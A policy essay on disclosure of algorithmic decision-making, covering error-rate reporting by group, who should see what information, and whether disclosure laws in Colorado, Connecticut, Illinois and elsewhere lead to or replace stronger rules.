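Privacy is a better reason to withhold data than to withhold a rule. A lender could announce, without revealing anything about a particular borrower, that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income. But its training data contain people's debts and missed payments. Removing the names may not be enough if a neighbour could recognise someone from their age, job and street.

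Even totals can expose people in small groups. If a lender reports that it refused all three women over 70 who applied from one village, anyone who knows that one of them applied also knows she was refused. The lender can merge small groups before publishing the figures, though this could hide a problem that affects only one group. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that organisations that can't release their data could say where it came from and how well it represents the people affected.

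### Why organisations may want too much secrecy

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests, and the other can't easily check what it does. A benefits agency clearly acts for the public. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private lenders, employers and landlords also do so for some purposes, because anti-discrimination laws make them partly responsible for carrying out the public's wishes.

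The argument rests on the fact that a lender benefits from secrecy while much of the harm falls on other people. It largely holds even if the lender replies that it works for its shareholders and merely has to obey the law.

Such an organisation may put too little effort into its model, or concentrate on the mistakes that others will notice. A lender, for example, sees every default, but the reliable borrowers it refuses go elsewhere, so those mistakes are harder to notice. Automation doesn't solve this, because people still choose the data and design the system. Amazon developed CV-screening software that systematically disadvantaged women, probably because it learned from the company's past hiring.

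Disclosure could bring the organisation lawsuits, bad publicity and demands for expensive improvements, while most of the benefits go to others. Cofone and Strandburg therefore say that courts and regulators should test its claims that disclosure would enable gaming or reveal trade secrets, looking first at the mistakes the system makes.

### What an equal error rate can hide

Organisations can disclose their error patterns safely. Knowing that a lender wrongly refuses 18 per cent of reliable borrowers doesn't help an applicant get a loan or a competitor copy the model. Cofone and Strandburg would make organisations publish such error rates for important decisions, along with the share of each group that receives a favourable decision.

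Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and half of each group would repay. The lender makes 100 mistakes in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 | 410 |
| Would repay, refused | 50 | 90 |
| Would default, approved | 50 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 450 | 490 |
| **Overall error rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **Reliable borrowers refused** | 10% | 18% |
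| **Defaulters approved** | 10% | 2% |

The lender can truthfully report 90 per cent accuracy for both groups. It would also pass the four-fifths test, because it approves 420 people in the second group and 500 in the first, a ratio of 0.84. Yet it refuses nearly twice as many reliable borrowers in the second group as in the first, and defaulters in the first group are five times as likely to get a loan as those in the second.

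Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the lender would have to justify this difference. It might say a default costs more than a lost customer. That could explain why it prefers wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals, but not why it does so only in the second group. Or it might say it has less data about the second group. A regulator could then ask how many people from that group are in the training data, and what it would cost to collect more. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the lender would have to disclose more about the model, perhaps in stages.

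Sometimes an imbalance is deliberate. Cofone and Strandburg would expect a food-aid programme to make more wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals, because leaving a family hungry does more harm than helping one that doesn't qualify. The COMPAS dispute showed that error rates can also differ because the groups' underlying rates differ. The figures should therefore create a presumption that the lender can rebut, as Cofone and Strandburg propose.

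Lenders can only estimate their wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg reply that lenders can make these estimates from test data and publish their method, and that regulators might ban a system if its deployer has no error figures. This approach works better for a benefits agency, which can reinvestigate a sample of refused claims. A lender's test data may cover only people who got loans, so the lender would need to make trial loans to refused applicants or get records of how they repaid other lenders. Without such evidence, a regulator could still ask the lender to explain a large gap in approval rates.

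### Who should see what

Talbert agrees with Cofone and Strandburg that different people should see different information. They disagree most clearly about figures that compare groups. Talbert would have deployers report significant disparities to regulators but not to the public, while Cofone and Strandburg would publish them. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold these figures, because nobody can use them to raise their own score. The table combines the two proposals with the kinds of information that proved useful in the earlier cases.

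| Audience | What it could see | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects | The facts recorded about them, the reasons, and how to challenge the decision | Correct mistakes and qualify next time | They can't see patterns, and a few may game the rule |
| The public | Results and errors by group, the system's purpose, and the sources of its data | Compare deployers and demand explanations | Few people look, and small groups may be identifiable |
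| Approved researchers | Detailed records, in a secure setting | Find problems that nobody thought to report | Someone has to approve them |
| Auditors | The model, its code and test data | Check the system against stated criteria | The organisation they examine may be paying them |
| Regulators | Anything they need, on demand | Order changes and impose fines | They may lack staff, skill or will |

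The US Census Bureau already runs secure centres where researchers can study records closed to the public. Talbert suggests a similar arrangement for algorithms, since researchers have no score of their own to improve and may face less political pressure than regulators. Cofone and Strandburg add that confidentiality agreements could limit what researchers do with the information, and that a union or campaign group could examine a system on behalf of its members.

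If only regulators received the reasons for decisions, applicants would lose the chance to correct errors in their files. Telling a loan applicant which job start date the lender recorded does little to help her game the system, because she already knows when she started.

### Whether the false belief moves to the regulator

When lenders disclose a model only to regulators, applicants don't receive a misleading description of it, but they may still assume that regulators use their access. A regulator with access to 4,000 systems but enough staff to examine only 60 a year would examine each one about once in 67 years. Every lender could still truthfully write in its refusal letters that the regulator has full access to its model.

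The belief that somebody is in charge would sometimes be true. If the regulator tests every important model each year and can order changes, applicants have good reason to believe it, which a clearer refusal letter can't give them. But if the regulator is weak, keeping the information from everyone else makes its weakness harder to discover. Neither proposal includes evidence about how much scrutiny people think regulators provide, so the size of this effect is unknown.

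New York's hiring law shows why outsiders need access to some information. State auditors found far more potential problems in the posted audits than city staff had. The state auditors might have obtained the documents even if employers hadn't posted them, but independent researchers needed the posted audits to show how much data was missing.

Talbert concedes that disclosure to regulators is useful only to the extent that they can interpret it. To remedy this, Talbert proposes stronger regulatory powers, independent auditors and better rights to challenge decisions rather than public disclosure, because that would shift enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the results. This is a reasonable aim for a legislature willing to pay for a capable regulator, but it offers little protection until one exists.

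Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that regulators and auditors can create principal-agent problems of their own. The public could check on a regulator much as it could on a lender. The regulator could publish how many systems it examined, what faults it found and what it ordered deployers to change, alongside each lender's errors by group. Publishing this would not help anyone game a credit score, but a journalist who saw 50 wrongful refusals in one group and 90 in the other could ask the regulator what it had done about them.

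## Whether disclosure rules lead to stronger rules or replace them

Publishing how many applicants a lender wrongly refused does not help those applicants unless somebody acts on the figures. Defenders of disclosure as a first step expect legislatures to use what they learn to write stronger rules. Critics expect legislatures to stop at disclosure, because legislators can say they have dealt with the problem and voters will believe them.

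### Twenty-five years of privacy notices

Online privacy in the United States is the longest test of the two predictions. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that only 14 per cent told visitors anything about what they did with personal data. It pressed companies to post notices, and two years later 88 per cent of a random sample had done so. But only a fifth of the sites that collected data also gave people some choice, access and security, so a majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a law. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress passed no general privacy law in the next two decades.

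The notices did mislead people. In a national survey by Joseph Turow in 2003, 57 per cent of adults who used the internet at home believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their data with other companies. Few were likely to find out otherwise, because reading the policy of every site they visited would take Americans about 201 hours a year each, as Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008. Turow's survey is better evidence of a false belief than anyone has produced for AI decision-making systems, although the belief was about protection, not human control.

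Yet the belief doesn't seem to have ended the demand for stronger law. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 75 per cent of American adults wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Congress had other reasons for failing to act, including a long dispute over whether a federal law should override state ones. Some states did eventually add stronger rules to disclosure, though in Maryland this took about 25 years. Its 2024 privacy law limits companies to collecting the data they reasonably need for the product a customer has asked for, whatever their notices say.

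### Why legislatures keep choosing disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure nearly always fails, because people have too many disclosures to read and too little knowledge to use them. Lawmakers choose it anyway, since it costs the treasury almost nothing, offends few interest groups and appears to respect people's choices. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to order a longer or clearer one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that disclosure can deter lawmakers from adopting better but more expensive rules. The book contains a great deal of evidence that disclosures fail to inform people, but its claim about better rules rests mainly on lawmakers' incentives.

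American mortgage law offers some support for both sides. Lenders have had to disclose the cost of a loan since 1968, but Congress did not require mortgage lenders in general to check that borrowers could repay until 2010, after a financial crisis. But a 1975 law made banks disclose where they lent, and two years later Congress told regulators to assess whether banks served the poorer neighbourhoods in which they took deposits. The same neighbourhood campaigners had pushed for both laws and wanted the lending figures so they could demand the second, which may explain why it came so quickly.

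Monika Zalnieriute blames companies more than legislators. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), she argues that large technology companies promote transparency, for example by publishing reports on government requests for data, to draw attention away from their power and practices. If she is right, we should expect companies to support disclosure rules when the alternative is a limit on their conduct, even if they don't value disclosure itself.

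### Experiments on substitution

Disclosure can also weaken the discloser's restraint. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more for higher guesses suggested about $20 when this was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the payment, but not by enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 to $18.

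To explain the worse advice, Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount what they said, and that the warning may have eased their consciences. A lender that has told applicants it uses software might likewise take less care over the software, but nobody has tested this. In a later experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), advisers were more truthful when disclosure came with a power to punish them. This result favours adopting disclosure and sanctions together.

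The closest test of whether a mild measure reduces support for a strong one comes from climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and told participants how little the nudge would achieve. The experiments measured stated opinions about a different policy, but they make it more plausible that a disclosure law could reduce support for limits on error rates, especially if its sponsors oversell it.

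### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed the stronger law first. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May of that year, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The act presumed that a lender had used reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed and reviewed its system, and gave people the required notices and appeals. Much of the duty of care therefore consisted of paperwork, but the state's attorney general could try to rebut the presumption if a lender's system produced bad results despite good paperwork.

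Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations", Bloomberg Government reported in *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The next month he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsors called for changes. After a bill to amend the act failed in 2025, Polis called a special session that August. Simon recounts in *Colorado’s AI Act* that more than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the leading bill, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", which would have replaced the 2024 act with rules focused on disclosure.

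Even that bill failed. Its sponsor dropped a requirement to tell rejected people which 20 of their characteristics had most influenced the decision, but talks collapsed over a clause that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for violations. The legislature only postponed the 2024 act, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Simon took the act's survival as a sign of resilience.

The act never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the act would force developers to discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarises a related argument, that deployers facing liability would adjust their systems to eliminate disparities between groups. The act's supporters presumably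 intended it to put pressure on deployers to reduce disparities, and a notice creates much less of that pressure.

The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares what the two laws require of a lender.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
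|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No, but older discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and annual review | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | The principal reasons | A plain description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
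| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's 2026 act dropped the duty of care but kept the disclosure duties in a somewhat thinner form. It also kept people's power to challenge a decision. The 2024 act already contained a right to human review, although *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes it as new. The 2026 act defines that right better: the reviewer needs training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. This law could help an applicant whose file has the wrong start date for her job, but a woman refused because the model is biased against women would have to rely on older discrimination law.

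The 2026 act at least provides that compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law, so a lender can't defend a discrimination suit by showing that it gave the required notices. It also voids contracts that shift a software company's or lender's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination onto the other. Colorado's separate ban on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms remains in force. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the act has no exemption for small businesses and covers tools that merely assist a decision, which California's rules generally don't.

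### Who accepted disclosure, and why

Colorado replaced a substantive duty with disclosure requirements, but there is little sign that disclosure had reassured anyone there. Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone sponsored both the original law and its replacement. In 2025 Titone accused technology companies of not wanting to be responsible for their products. The sponsors seem to have settled for what they could pass. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own AI act.

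This partly fits Zalnieriute's account. Business groups attacked the duty of care, and a disclosure law then passed both houses by an overwhelming majority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But while companies may prefer disclosure to a duty of care, they have kept fighting over the disclosure law too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." EPIC, a privacy group, complained in the same month that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility.

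The legislature also remained willing to adopt stronger rules. *Summary of Legislation 2026* (Vivek, 2026) lists other bills from the same session. One bars insurers and public health programmes from paying for psychotherapy conducted by AI, and another restricts such therapy directly. The legislature also voted to ban the use of surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but Polis vetoed that bill. These bills suggest that disclosure had not satisfied the demand for action.

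### Connecticut

Connecticut followed a similar path but never enacted the stronger law. In 2024 its Senate passed a bill with a duty of care much like Colorado's, but the bill died in the House after the governor opposed it. Senate Bill 5, which became law in 2026, instead makes employers disclose their use of automated tools in employment decisions, for systems deployed from 1 October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that these provisions require no risk assessments or internal governance and don't address "algorithmic discrimination". Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) describes the law as narrower than Colorado's.

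Connecticut was left with disclosure rules after a stronger proposal failed. Without them, employers would have had no new duties, so it makes little sense to say that disclosure displaced a duty of care. It could still do so later if legislators come to regard the subject as settled. It is too early to tell, because no employer has to comply for another ten months.

### Illinois

The clearest progression is in Illinois, where the legislature acted three times on hiring software. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse video interviews have had to tell applicants, explain how it works and get their consent. Since 2022, employers that rely solely on such analysis to choose whom to interview in person have had to report the race and ethnicity of those they accept and reject. A state department must tell the governor and legislature each year whether the figures show racial bias.

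The third law took effect in January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to require notice when employers use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and it forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. Employers also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Suppose an employer tells every applicant that software will rank them, and the software ranks people from mostly Black districts lower because of their postcodes. The 2020 law would have required only notice, an explanation and consent, but the new law forbids this ranking even if the employer gives proper notice.

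The ban is a smaller change than it looks, because employment discrimination was already unlawful in Illinois. The fact that the ban followed the reports doesn't establish that they led to it, but it does refute any claim that disclosure rules always prevent stronger ones.

### Laws on the largest developers

State laws on the companies that build the most powerful AI models seem to be moving faster from disclosure to stronger rules. These laws concern catastrophic risks rather than decisions about loans or jobs, but the politics are similar. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York adopted comparable duties that December. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm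 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The progression is less impressive if one starts a year earlier. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the milder Senate Bill 53 followed. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor. In both states disclosure was again the compromise. Within two years of the veto, Illinois adopted one of the duties California had failed to enact, the audit.

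An audit is also only a partial step toward a substantive duty. It can establish whether a company follows its published plan, but the plan itself may be weak. California's disclosure rules may have made it easier for Illinois to adopt its stronger rule, by getting companies used to writing safety frameworks, but California has not yet adopted such a rule itself.

### What the sequence can show about cause

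States that want to regulate AI are likely to pass both disclosure laws and stronger rules, so it is hard to tell whether one leads to the other. Suppose ten states pass disclosure laws and ten don't. Eight of the first ten and four of the second have legislatures that favour regulation. Three in four of these legislatures later adopt a duty of care, whether or not they passed a disclosure law, and none of the others do. Six of the states with disclosure laws will then have a duty of care, against three of the states without. Disclosure will seem to have doubled the chance of a stronger rule even though it had no effect. Similarly, where companies are strong enough to keep every law weak, disclosure can seem to block stronger rules when the companies' influence is the real cause.

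With only a handful of states and two or three years of history, statistics can't separate these explanations. The details of each case help a little. In Colorado, lobbying, a lawsuit and federal pressure are enough to explain the loss of the duty of care without appealing to voters' false beliefs. Nobody knows what would have happened if disclosure had not been available as a compromise. Two of the four bills in the 2025 special session would have repealed the act almost entirely, so the alternative might have been a weaker law rather than a stronger one.

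Researchers could test whether disclosure reduces public demand for stronger rules with an experiment like the one Hagmann and colleagues ran on the carbon tax. They could tell half of a sample of Coloradans about the new notices, then ask the whole sample whether lenders should face a legal limit on wrongful refusals. Much lower support among those told about the notices would be the first direct evidence that disclosure has this effect.

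A legislature can also write a disclosure rule in a way that makes stronger rules more likely to follow. Illinois's annual report on racial bias gives legislators figures and a regular occasion to act on them. Colorado's 2026 act does much less. Lenders must keep records of their compliance for three years, but they don't have to send the state any error rates or refusal rates by group. The attorney general must report to the legislature each January from 2028, but only on how many enforcement actions there were and how many times companies were given a chance to correct a violation. That duty expires at the start of 2030, after two reports. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would add less than half of one employee's work.
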